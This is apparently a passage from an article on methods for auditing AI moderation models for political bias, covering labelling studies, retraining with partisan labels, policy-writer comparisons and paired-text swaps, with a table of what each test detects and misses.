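Many teams use a model whose developer doesn't release the training labels. They can still run the labelling study, the swaps and the comparison of errors, which need only the model's verdicts. As a baseline for chance, they can measure how often the model changes its verdict when given the same text twice. They should also record the model's version and the test date, because an update can change the results.

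These tests don't show why a closed model leans one way. Where a developer lets customers train a model further, a team could do so with each political group's labels. That would measure how far new labels can move the model, but it would be little evidence of how much the original labels influenced it. Persona prompting can't replace real annotators either, because simulated conservatives may not label content as real ones do.

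If the system follows a written policy, the test varies who writes the policy instead of who annotates the data. The team can ask several liberal and several conservative writers to expand the same one-line ban on hate speech into detailed guidelines, then run the model under each draft. If verdicts change more often between drafts from opposite sides than between drafts from the same side, they depend on the writers' politics. Running the model under policies that are meant to differ tests whether it responds to changes in policy.

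### What each test can find

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling study with a mixed-effects model | Political gaps in labels, including opposite gaps on different content types | Whether the gaps persist in the trained system |
| Retraining, compared with random halves | Verdicts that change with the annotators' politics by more than chance | Small differences spread over many texts; influence from text that all the models learned from |
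| Rule-writing comparison | Differences in which moral point annotators raise | Differences in how they rate the same rule |
| Paired-text swaps | Harsher treatment of attacks on one party | Issues with no fair mirror image; the source of the difference, unless combined with retraining |
| Errors and agreement by user group | Whom the verdicts suit, and on which content types | Why they suit one group better |
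| Change of policy or viewpoint setting | Whether the system responds to different moral views as intended | Dependence on the original annotators |
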